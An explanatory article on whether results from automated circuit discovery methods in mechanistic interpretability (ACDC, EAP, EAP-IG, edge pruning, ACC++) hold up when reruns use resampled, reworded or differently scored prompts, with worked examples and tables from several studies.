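# How much of the reported progress in automated circuit discovery survives reruns

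## What automated circuit discovery does and what a rerun can change

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding circuits in a neural network. A circuit is a small subset of the network's internal connections that, on its own, does roughly what the full network does on a narrow task. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to what the network does. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, through long series of experiments. Since 2023 they have had algorithms for the search, and they keep publishing new ones, usually with a graph that shows the new method scoring higher than the old one.

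Often nobody knows whether one method would still outperform another if someone repeated the comparison. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complain in *MIB*, a benchmark with fixed tasks and models for comparing such methods, that researchers tend to test new methods against old ones in ad hoc ways. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that papers seldom include uncertainty estimates for the circuits they report. Going through a single run step by step helps show what a rerun could change.

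### A transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between word positions, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and every later component takes that total as input.

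Each component's input is a sum of separate terms. For example, a head in layer 8 receives the word embeddings plus the outputs of each earlier head and MLP block. The transformer can therefore be drawn as a graph, with the components as nodes and these terms as edges. Changing one term in one component's input, while leaving the others alone, is an intervention on a single edge.

GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that most of this literature studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in it. This total matches a graph in which each head has three separate inputs, two that determine where the head looks and one that determines what it copies. In that graph, 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards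 Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,923 edges in the same model. The difference of 432, or three for each of the 144 heads, matches the number of edges added by also counting the links inside each head. This difference hardly matters, but researchers choose how to draw the graph, and Conmy and colleagues used a coarser one, without the three separate inputs, for their best-known example.

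### Measuring one edge

The basic measurement is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. Nearly every paper on the subject includes the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary".

The first run uses this clean prompt to measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The second run uses a corrupted prompt, with the second "John" replaced by a third name, such as "Sally". Either of the first two names now fits, so the preference nearly disappears. Hanna and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones.

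The third run uses the clean prompt again, except that at a single edge the receiving component gets the signal that the sender produced on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference drops from 3.80 to 3.10 (an invented figure), the edge's effect on this prompt is 0.70. If the difference stays at 3.80, either the edge carried nothing that the model needed here, or something else made up for the loss.

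The swap also works in the other direction, with a clean signal put into a corrupted run. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that corrupting a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

### Scoring the edges and selecting a subset

Discovery has two stages. The first scores each edge's importance, averaged over a set of prompts. The second uses a rule, such as "keep the 300 highest", to turn the scores into a circuit. Méloux and colleagues, who describe the procedure this way, point out that the second stage can turn small changes in the scores into large differences between circuits. For example, if the edges ranked 290th to 310th have nearly equal scores, a slightly different set of prompts can change which of them are kept.

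Scoring every edge exactly takes a lot of computation. Méloux and colleagues estimate two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model on one input) per edge per prompt, which comes to about 65 million for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts. The published methods differ mainly in how they avoid this computation.

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, scores and selects in the same sweep. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries the incoming edges in turn. It replaces the signal on an edge with its corrupted value and checks how far the output has moved from the full model's output. The yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The rule is

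KL without the edge − KL with the edge < τ

and where it holds, the edge goes for good. The threshold τ is the researcher's to set. With the τ of 0.0575 that Conmy and colleagues used for their main IOI figure, an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.30 to 0.33 goes, and the test of the next edge starts from 0.33.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone barely changes the model's output, but removing both changes it severely. ACDC therefore drops whichever edge it tests first and has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues list the order as a free setting and report one case in which it changed their results.

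ACDC tests each edge once, which takes about 32,500 forward passes over the prompts for GPT-2 small. A run on the coarser graph with 50 prompts took eight minutes on one data-centre GPU, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the number of passes as growing exponentially with the number of nodes. This overstates the growth, which is linear in edges and at worst quadratic in nodes, because the algorithm visits each edge only once.

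Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching, EAP, which estimates all the edge scores at once from gradients. A gradient is a slope: it gives the change in the model's loss for a tiny change in some internal signal. (The loss here is just the logit difference with its sign flipped, so higher is worse.) If the slope is known, and so is the distance the signal would travel under patching, then slope times distance approximates the effect without anyone doing the patching:

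EAP score = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the signal on the edge in the clean run, a′ is the signal in the corrupted run, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving component's input, taken on the clean prompt. All three are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Because a component's input is the sum of its incoming signals, g is the same for every edge into that component. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to get gradients, therefore gives g for every edge in the graph. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, however many edges there are. Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

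EAP can misjudge an edge because it measures the slope of the loss at only one point. Suppose the loss falls steadily by one unit as the edge's signal rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge raises the loss by one unit, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at 3 is zero.

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG for this case. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a model's output to its input words. Instead of one gradient, the method takes the average of several, at inputs blended from the corrupted and the clean prompt:

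EAP-IG score = (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

The gradient gₖ comes from an input that lies a fraction k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. The last step is the clean prompt, so with m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. In the example above, if we use five steps and the signal moves in proportion to the blend, it passes through 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is −1 at the first of these and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.2, and multiplying by the distance of −3 gives 0.6. The true value is 1. More steps would bring the estimate closer to it, though Hanna and colleagues found that three steps already gave good circuits and chose five to be safe. Five steps require five forward and backward passes per prompt, or about five times the compute of EAP.

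The name "EAP-IG" covers more than one procedure, so a paper that reports beating it may have beaten either of two methods. One version blends the model's inputs. Another blends its internal activations and has to go through the model layer by layer, so the computation grows with depth. Méloux and colleagues treat the two as separate estimators.

The method used to turn scores into a circuit also matters. Taking the top-scoring edges can leave components with no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, and these contribute nothing to the circuit. Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already included. This guarantees every component a path to the output but not one from the input, so they prune whatever remains unconnected. In one of their EAP runs, pruning reduced a circuit from the 1,000 edges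 requested to 807.

Learned masks take a different route. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a dial w between 0 and 1 and feed the receiving component a blend:

signal = w · a + (1 − w) · a′

A dial set to 1 leaves its edge intact, and one set to 0 fully corrupts it. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the dials, keeping the KL divergence from the full model low while a penalty pushes the number of open edges down to a target. During training, the dial values are drawn at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 determines which edges stay. Because all the edges train together, whether one stays depends on the dial values of the others during training, which is not true of EAP.

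*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) presents a closely related method, Uniform Gradient Sampling. It keeps a running estimate, θ, of the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. For each prompt, it sets most edges fully on or fully off according to their probabilities, and sets the rest to random values in between. Only the in-between edges supply the gradients that update θ. An edge is set in between with probability θ(1 − θ), which is 25% when θ is 0.5 and 9% when θ is 0.9, so edges with θ near 0.5 supply gradients most often.

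The running time of a mask method depends on how long one trains, regardless of the number of edges. An Edge Pruning run on GPT-2 small processes about 96,000 examples, which for a set of 200 prompts is about 480 sweeps, each with a forward and a backward pass. On 200 prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues found that EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, and ACDC took a little over five hours. With 100,000 prompts, Edge Pruning took about as long as before, while EAP took more than three hours. These differences explain why repeated runs are quick for some methods and very slow for others, though they don't show which method finds better circuits.

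### The tasks, and a score for the circuit

Two more tasks recur alongside IOI. In Greater-Than, the prompt is something like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should complete it with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt changes the first year to end in 01, which removes the reason to avoid low numbers. The measure is the total probability on valid endings minus the total on invalid ones. In subject-verb agreement, "The keys on the cabinet" takes "are", and the corrupted prompt replaces "keys" with "key", which takes "is". All three tasks are simple enough for GPT-2 small, and it is obvious how to corrupt their prompts. For IOI and Greater-Than, researchers have also worked out circuits by hand that can be used for comparison.

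The standard test of a finished circuit is to ablate everything outside it, usually by giving all the other edges their corrupted signals, and to see how much of the behaviour is left. In its simplest form faithfulness is a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is a value of the task measure, and "nothing" is the model with every edge ablated. With the IOI averages above, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.05 has a faithfulness of (3.05 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.80. A value of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model. The ratio can go above 1 because some components push the output away from the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. MIB's two scores, CPR and CMD, summarise this ratio over many circuit sizes.

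### Where the free choices enter

Researchers choose the prompts, and their choices differ even when they call the task by the same name, IOI. Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from one template, Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 sentences, and Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 training sentences drawn from 30 templates. To make the corrupted prompts, Conmy and colleagues replaced all the names, while Hanna and colleagues replaced only the repeated one. Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted input largely defines the task, since choosing Mary over John is a different problem from choosing Mary over a random name.

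The search itself can also vary between runs. Mask methods draw random numbers that change with the seed, and ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. EAP's formula gives the same scores every time when the prompts and model are fixed, so rerunning it with a new seed would not test how stable its results are.

Researchers also choose the circuit's size, which they set through a threshold, a number of edges or a target sparsity. For the ablation, they can replace a signal with its corrupted version, zero, its average over many prompts or, as Li and Janson propose, the constant that does the least damage. They also choose one score to guide the search and another to grade the result, and the two can differ. Some methods limit these options. EAP, for example, cannot use the KL divergence to guide its search, because the unpatched model's divergence from itself on the clean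 prompt is zero, which is the minimum, and every slope is zero at a minimum.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish variance, the effect of redrawing the data, from robustness, the effect of changing the settings. To measure variance, they resample the prompts with replacement a hundred times and run the whole discovery procedure on each sample. This is a rerun in the strict sense, while changing a setting, such as the ablation, is a rerun in a looser sense. Both matter when judging whether one method really beats another.

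### Edges, score and ranking

When a result "replicates", at least three things may have held up: the edges the method found, the circuit's score, or the ranking of the methods. One can hold up without the others. In an invented example, two methods each produce a circuit of 100 edges. A second team reruns both methods on new prompts, and a third team rescores the original circuits with a different ablation.

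| | First run | New prompts | Same circuits, new ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Edges of A's first circuit still present | 100 | 40 | 100 |

On new prompts, method A's score barely changes, but 60 of its 100 edges are different and B now scores higher. With the new ablation, the edges are the same by construction and A still beats B, but the rerun does not reproduce the score of 0.86. A paper's claim of improvement depends on the ranking holding, while a claim to have found the connections the model uses depends on the edges staying the same.

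Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a simple copying task and got circuits that had different edges but did the same job. But Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail. The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it recovered none of the model's performance on the task. Leaving out a single edge can greatly reduce faithfulness, and they identify the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP block as often crucial.

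### Measuring overlap, and what chance would give

The usual measure of agreement between two sets of edges is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two 100-edge circuits share 72 edges, each has 28 of its own, so the union holds 72 + 28 + 28 = 128 edges and the index is 72 / 128 = 0.56. The same overlap sounds better when reported as "72% of the edges recur".

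Unequal circuit sizes lower the Jaccard index further. If a 100-edge circuit sits wholly inside a 200-edge one, the index is only 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues compared two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, one with 1,041 edges and the other with 1,464. The paper reports the 653 shared edges as 62.7% of the smaller circuit, but the Jaccard index is 0.35.

Two random circuits with n and K edges, drawn from a model with N edges, would share nK / N edges on average. For the CodeLlama pair, where N is 3.87 million, that is 0.39 of an edge, so the real overlap is about 1,660 times the chance level (the paper reports over 1,700). When both circuits keep the same share p of the edges, the Jaccard index expected by chance is close to p / (2 − p). For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, this gives the following values.

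| Share of edges kept | Edges in each circuit | Shared by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 325 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 81 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 325 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 1,300 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 8,123 | 0.33 |

An index of 0.33 is therefore remarkable for two circuits of 1% and worthless for two that keep half the model.

Hanna and colleagues test overlaps for significance with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random draws of a given size share at least a certain number of items. Small circuits can pass this test with very little overlap. Two random 100-edge circuits in GPT-2 small share three or more edges only about 0.4% of the time, so three shared edges are significant at the 1% level, even though the Jaccard index is only 0.015.

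Random circuits are a weak baseline, because real circuits have to connect the input to the output and many of them need the same few early edges. Circuits for other tasks are a stricter baseline. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different behaviours in GPT-2 small often have an edge overlap between 0.05 and 0.15, compared with roughly 0.01 by chance. If two runs on the same task overlap no more than that, their circuits are no more similar than those for two different tasks, such as IOI and subject-verb agreement.

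## How much the circuit changes with the prompts

A researcher can rerun a discovery on new prompts from the same source, which keep the sentence patterns and change only the names, places or years. Or they can keep the task and word it differently, for instance by swapping the order of the names. If the circuit changes with every new set of prompts from the same source, the prompts were too few or the method is noisy, and a larger prompt set should help. If it changes only with the wording, the model may handle the two wordings differently, and more prompts won't make the circuits match.

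### One edge, many prompts

Méloux and colleagues begin by treating the effect of a single edge as a random variable. Patching gives a different effect for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, so a researcher with a finite set of prompts can only estimate the average effect over all the prompts the task could include.

They measured the variation in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than by patching every edge on every prompt, without a gradient shortcut. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half the mean effect. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. For an edge with a mean effect of 0.10, exact patching would typically give values between 0.05 and 0.15, while EAP's estimates would often fall near zero or have the wrong sign.

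EAP's estimates generally have a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but the ratio of standard deviation to mean is higher because the mean shrinks more. This only partly fits the conclusion of Méloux and colleagues that EAP adds noise to the true variation, since random error on top of the exact effects would have increased the standard deviation. Underestimation is a likelier cause, because EAP gives an edge almost no score when the slope is flat at the clean prompt. If this happens on only some prompts, the mean falls and the relative spread grows. Extra prompts would not correct this, because EAP would make the same underestimates on them.

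The error that ordinary variation causes in an edge's average score falls with the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the error is about 10% with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. An error of 3% can still reorder edges with nearly equal scores at the cut-off, but it should not change the top of the ranking.

### New prompts from the same source

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts with replacement (the bootstrap), which leaves out about 37% of them each time. They also generated entirely new datasets for the same task and paraphrased the prompts. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for the new datasets and 0.799 for the paraphrases. In their reading, specific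 edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is somewhat more stable when the prompts change.

Their appendix breaks the averages down by task and model. Circuit error here is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Jaccard: bootstrap | Jaccard: new datasets | Jaccard: paraphrases | Circuit error, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
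| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21, 0.24, 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21, 0.18, 0.17 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66, 0.15, 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69, 0.22, 0.18 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Subject-verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run | 0.80, 0.77 |
| Subject-verb, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run | 0.75, 0.74 |
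| Subject-verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run | 0.08, 0.06 |

The three averages don't cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which they considered too simple, so the average for paraphrases covers five rows and the others cover eight. On the five shared rows, the Jaccard index is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, a wider gap than the published averages show. Over all available rows, paraphrased prompts seem to halve the average error, from 0.300 with new datasets to 0.150, but on the shared rows the figures are 0.164 and 0.148. The perfect 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge.

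The prompts alone seem unlikely to explain why the bootstrap is the least stable of the three. A bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh draws of the same size, so new datasets should give roughly the same overlap, but here they give far more. Something else probably differs between the columns, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. The errors also suggest this. For IOI in the two Llama models, the error is 0.66 and 0.69 under the bootstrap but 0.15 and 0.22 with new datasets. In GPT-2 small, the error falls from 0.11 to 0.03, yet the KL divergence from the full model, which should also fall, rises about 38-fold. The table therefore can't show whether rewording prompts changes a circuit less than resampling them does.

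Many of these circuits are also so small that one or two changed edges lower the index sharply. With the plain EAP-IG setting, the IOI circuit has 7 edges in both Llama models, and the Greater-Than circuits have 16 and 21. The Llama IOI circuits from the bootstrap also disagree with the full model on two thirds of the prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that do the task. GPT-2 small on IOI is a better case because its circuit has 20 edges, and an index of 0.67 means that two resamples typically share about 16 of them.

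Méloux and colleagues then kept the prompts fixed and changed how the method scored edges, combined scores across prompts, and ablated. They compared seven circuits per task with the group's median circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the Jaccard index went as low as 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI, and they describe the Greater-Than circuit as almost disjoint from the median one. The index also depends on the circuits' sizes. A 9-edge circuit and a 6-edge circuit that share one edge have an index of 0.071. In the base Llama model, a 448-edge IOI circuit has an index of 0.016 with the 7-edge median circuit, which is the value two circuits of these sizes have when the larger contains every edge of the smaller.

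In the same comparison, the error barely changes with the choice of edges. Five of the seven settings use the same ablation, and in the instruction-tuned Llama model all five have an error of 0.69 on IOI, with 3 to 12 edges, and 0.20 on Greater-Than, with 10 to 23 edges. In GPT-2 small, a 5-edge IOI circuit has an error of 0.10 and the 20-edge median circuit has an error of 0.11, though they share only one edge. At these sizes, the similar errors more likely come from ablating the rest of the model than from very different circuits doing equally well. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would test this.

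A larger experiment is more reassuring. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling, scoring, aggregation, ablation and pruning together and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80%. The edge from the layer-10 MLP block to the output was in 91.5%. So a small core of edges appears in most reruns, while a few hundred others appear in only some. The Jaccard index doesn't show this because it counts every edge equally.

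Méloux and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the word embeddings instead of replacing a word in the prompt. They used nine noise strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the relative spread of the Jaccard index was greatest at a strength of about 0.2. They consider the noise strength part of the question being asked, because slight and severe noise can bring out different edges.

Changes in a circuit's edges do not always matter for its practical use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) turns circuits into steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, two draws of example prompts gave circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were much closer, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and their effect on behaviour barely changed. The method averages over many features, so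 losing some edges and gaining others makes little difference. Two draws are very few, but the result is plausible for any use that averages in this way.

### The same task in other words

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that researchers usually find and analyse a circuit using one narrow prompt format, and asked whether the model reuses its IOI circuit when the format changes. Answering this fairly requires a comparison with resampling, on the same model and at the same circuit size.

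*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines language models that rate text on a scale. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, circuits of 200 edges in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by 65–70% when they came from two halves of the same prompt set. When the instruction was reworded, the new circuit overlapped with the original by 74.9%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than drawing other prompts did. Both figures are well above the 24–49% overlap for related rating tasks and the less than 5% for random edges. But the rewording was mild, since it only turned a question about the rating into a request for one.

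Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed the sentences much more. They took 1,000 prompts from each task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt with CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG. They then computed the Jaccard index between every pair of circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. They also found that circuits depend on the template in Pythia-160M and in the IOI task.

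Wu and colleagues found circuits with little overlap for one pair of prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the teachers prompt, the full model gives the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gives it a lead of 0.07. With the senators circuit instead, the wrong form leads by 0.22. The reverse swap does much less harm. On the senators prompt, the right form still leads by 0.26 with the teachers circuit, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

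Most people would say these prompts use different grammatical constructions rather than paraphrase each other. In the senators prompt, the noun that decides the verb comes near the beginning, so attention heads have to carry its number forward to the end. In the teachers prompt, that noun is the last word, so the information is already where it is needed. This difference alone could require different edges. Wu and colleagues' list of subject-verb templates includes several of each type.

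The near-zero overlap need not conflict with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases. The two numbers come from different tasks, since the paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement, and they compare different things. Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compare circuits that each come from a whole prompt set, usually with several templates. Suppose half of a task's prompts follow template A and half follow template B, and each template relies on 100 edges of its own. Two prompts from different templates then share no edges. But two large sets with the same half-and-half mix will both produce a circuit with edges from A and B, so the Jaccard index between those circuits can be close to 1.

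*Query Circuits* (2025) also reports low agreement for single prompts. The average Jaccard index was around 0.3, and only 30–50% of the edges in a single prompt's circuit were also in the circuit for the whole task.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a different kind of training would make a model use one circuit for all templates. They used small coding models whose developers had forced most of the weights to zero, which tends to give smaller circuits. One task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quote mark, and the other was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. They kept about 5.2% of the edges. On the quote task, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 for a model with 3.7 million non-zero weights and 0.37 for an ordinary model of similar quality. On the other task, it was 0.39 for both. Among the sparse models, those with fewer non-zero weights had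 more overlap between templates, up to 0.34 on the quote task and 0.45 on the other. But the overlap between the two tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

### Does a circuit work on the other wording?

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same job. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by running a circuit from one version of a task on the prompts of another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads where several objects are and has to name the one in a given box. The versions differ in difficulty, sentence structure or subject matter. For each version, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit that kept 5% of the edges, then tested the circuit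 on 200 other prompts.

They compared 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the version's own circuit by a larger margin than the choice of test prompts could explain.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
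| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures are large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The Jaccard index between the circuits for neighbouring positions was 0.60 to 0.76, and between the circuits for the first and eighth positions it was 0.41.

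Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that one task. Rai and colleagues set the margin for a failure by resampling only the test prompts and did not widen it for the 600 discovery prompts, though a second circuit from the same version would presumably also fall slightly short at times. A failure in one direction may only mean that the harder version needs additional edges. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. They occur in IOI in all three models and in entity binding in Qwen.

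Edge overlap poorly predicts whether one circuit will work in place of another. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance.

Rai and colleagues also confirmed that averaging over prompts can hide such differences. They ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of two tasks that use different circuits. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. The mixture's circuit reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. Of the edges in the mixture's circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. So a faithful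 circuit can be a combination of two circuits, and this can't be detected from its faithfulness.

They propose sorting the prompts before discovery. They record which edges account for 99% of each prompt's total score, group prompts with similar edges using a standard clustering algorithm, and find one circuit per group. This separated different tasks completely. Within a task, it worked for the clearest cases, the seven pairs of versions where each version's circuit fails on the other. In these pairs, 87–100% of the prompts landed in groups dominated by one version. Four of the seven also gave circuits that each worked on only one version, while random grouping suggested some boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

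### A method without corrupted prompts

The results so far come from EAP and its relatives, which compare each clean prompt with a corrupted one. When the template changes, the corruption often changes too, and that could be why the edges differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with ACC++, a method that needs no corrupted prompts and runs the model only once per prompt.

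ACC++ works backwards from the components that directly affect the answer. When an attention head attends strongly to a word, the method splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, then splits each contribution by direction. It ranks the resulting pieces by their influence on the attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that made the head attend to that word, and they become edges in the circuit. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the earlier heads it has found. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for an IOI prompt has 154 edges on average.

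These circuits also fall into clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters follow the order of the names, so when John gives the apple, prompts that begin "Mary and John" have different circuits from prompts that begin "John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, they follow smaller changes in wording. Franco and colleagues found that heads receive different signals in different clusters, which suggests that the model identifies the right name in different ways. When they gave the models IOI prompts in four languages, the components were largely the same across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

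An edge in ACC++ is more specific than an edge in EAP. It includes the word position and the direction of the signal as well as the two components, so two prompts can have different ACC++ edges but identical EAP edges. Some of the differences that Franco and colleagues found would disappear in an EAP graph. But their result makes it unlikely that the corrupted prompts alone explain why circuits cluster by template.

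### Components recur and neurons don't

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that how much a circuit changes with the prompts depends on the units used to describe it. They studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of units by EAP-IG score, and they defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

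The median share of a prompt's circuit that also belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6% for circuits made of heads and blocks, but 3.9% for circuits made of neurons. A second scoring method, relevance patching, gave 78.4% and 4.5%, respectively. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, also reports stable results for whole components, with a Jaccard index of 0.80 to 0.92 between runs with different seeds across twelve combinations of model and task.

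High agreement on heads and blocks is less informative than it looks, because the heads and blocks that recur on every prompt are mostly ones that the model needs for any task. Li and Subramani switched off each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the other five. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

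The neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to the task but differ from one prompt to the next. The IOI neuron circuit isn't even task-specific, because switching it off left the model's accuracy on IOI unchanged. So a paper can report high or low stability for the same method and prompts depending on whether it counts larger or smaller units. Most of this literature counts edges between heads and blocks instead, and neither of Li and Subramani's percentages can substitute for a measurement on edges.

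In their study, with heads and blocks, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an index of only 0.23. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than switching to prompts for a different task did.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by varying seven choices at once for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter and how widely the behaviour is spread. Two combinations of choices led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Holding the prompt wording fixed lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, holding the sample of prompts fixed lowered it by 0.1, and holding the evaluation score fixed lowered it by 13.8. The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.04, though the circuits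 ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and such unequal sizes force the index down. These results suggest that the prompts are among the less important choices for rough conclusions about IOI, but the experiment included only two wordings, and a statement about layers can stay the same while most of the edges change.

### Noise in the method or a fact about the model

Wu and colleagues found substantial overlap within groups of templates and almost none between them. Random noise in the edge scores can't produce this pattern, because it would affect two prompts from the same template as much as two from different templates. A systematic error could, for example if EAP-style scores were wrong in different ways on different templates. Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Exact patching, which uses no gradients, still gives effects that vary by about half their mean, and ACC++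 also finds clusters, although it uses a quite different method.

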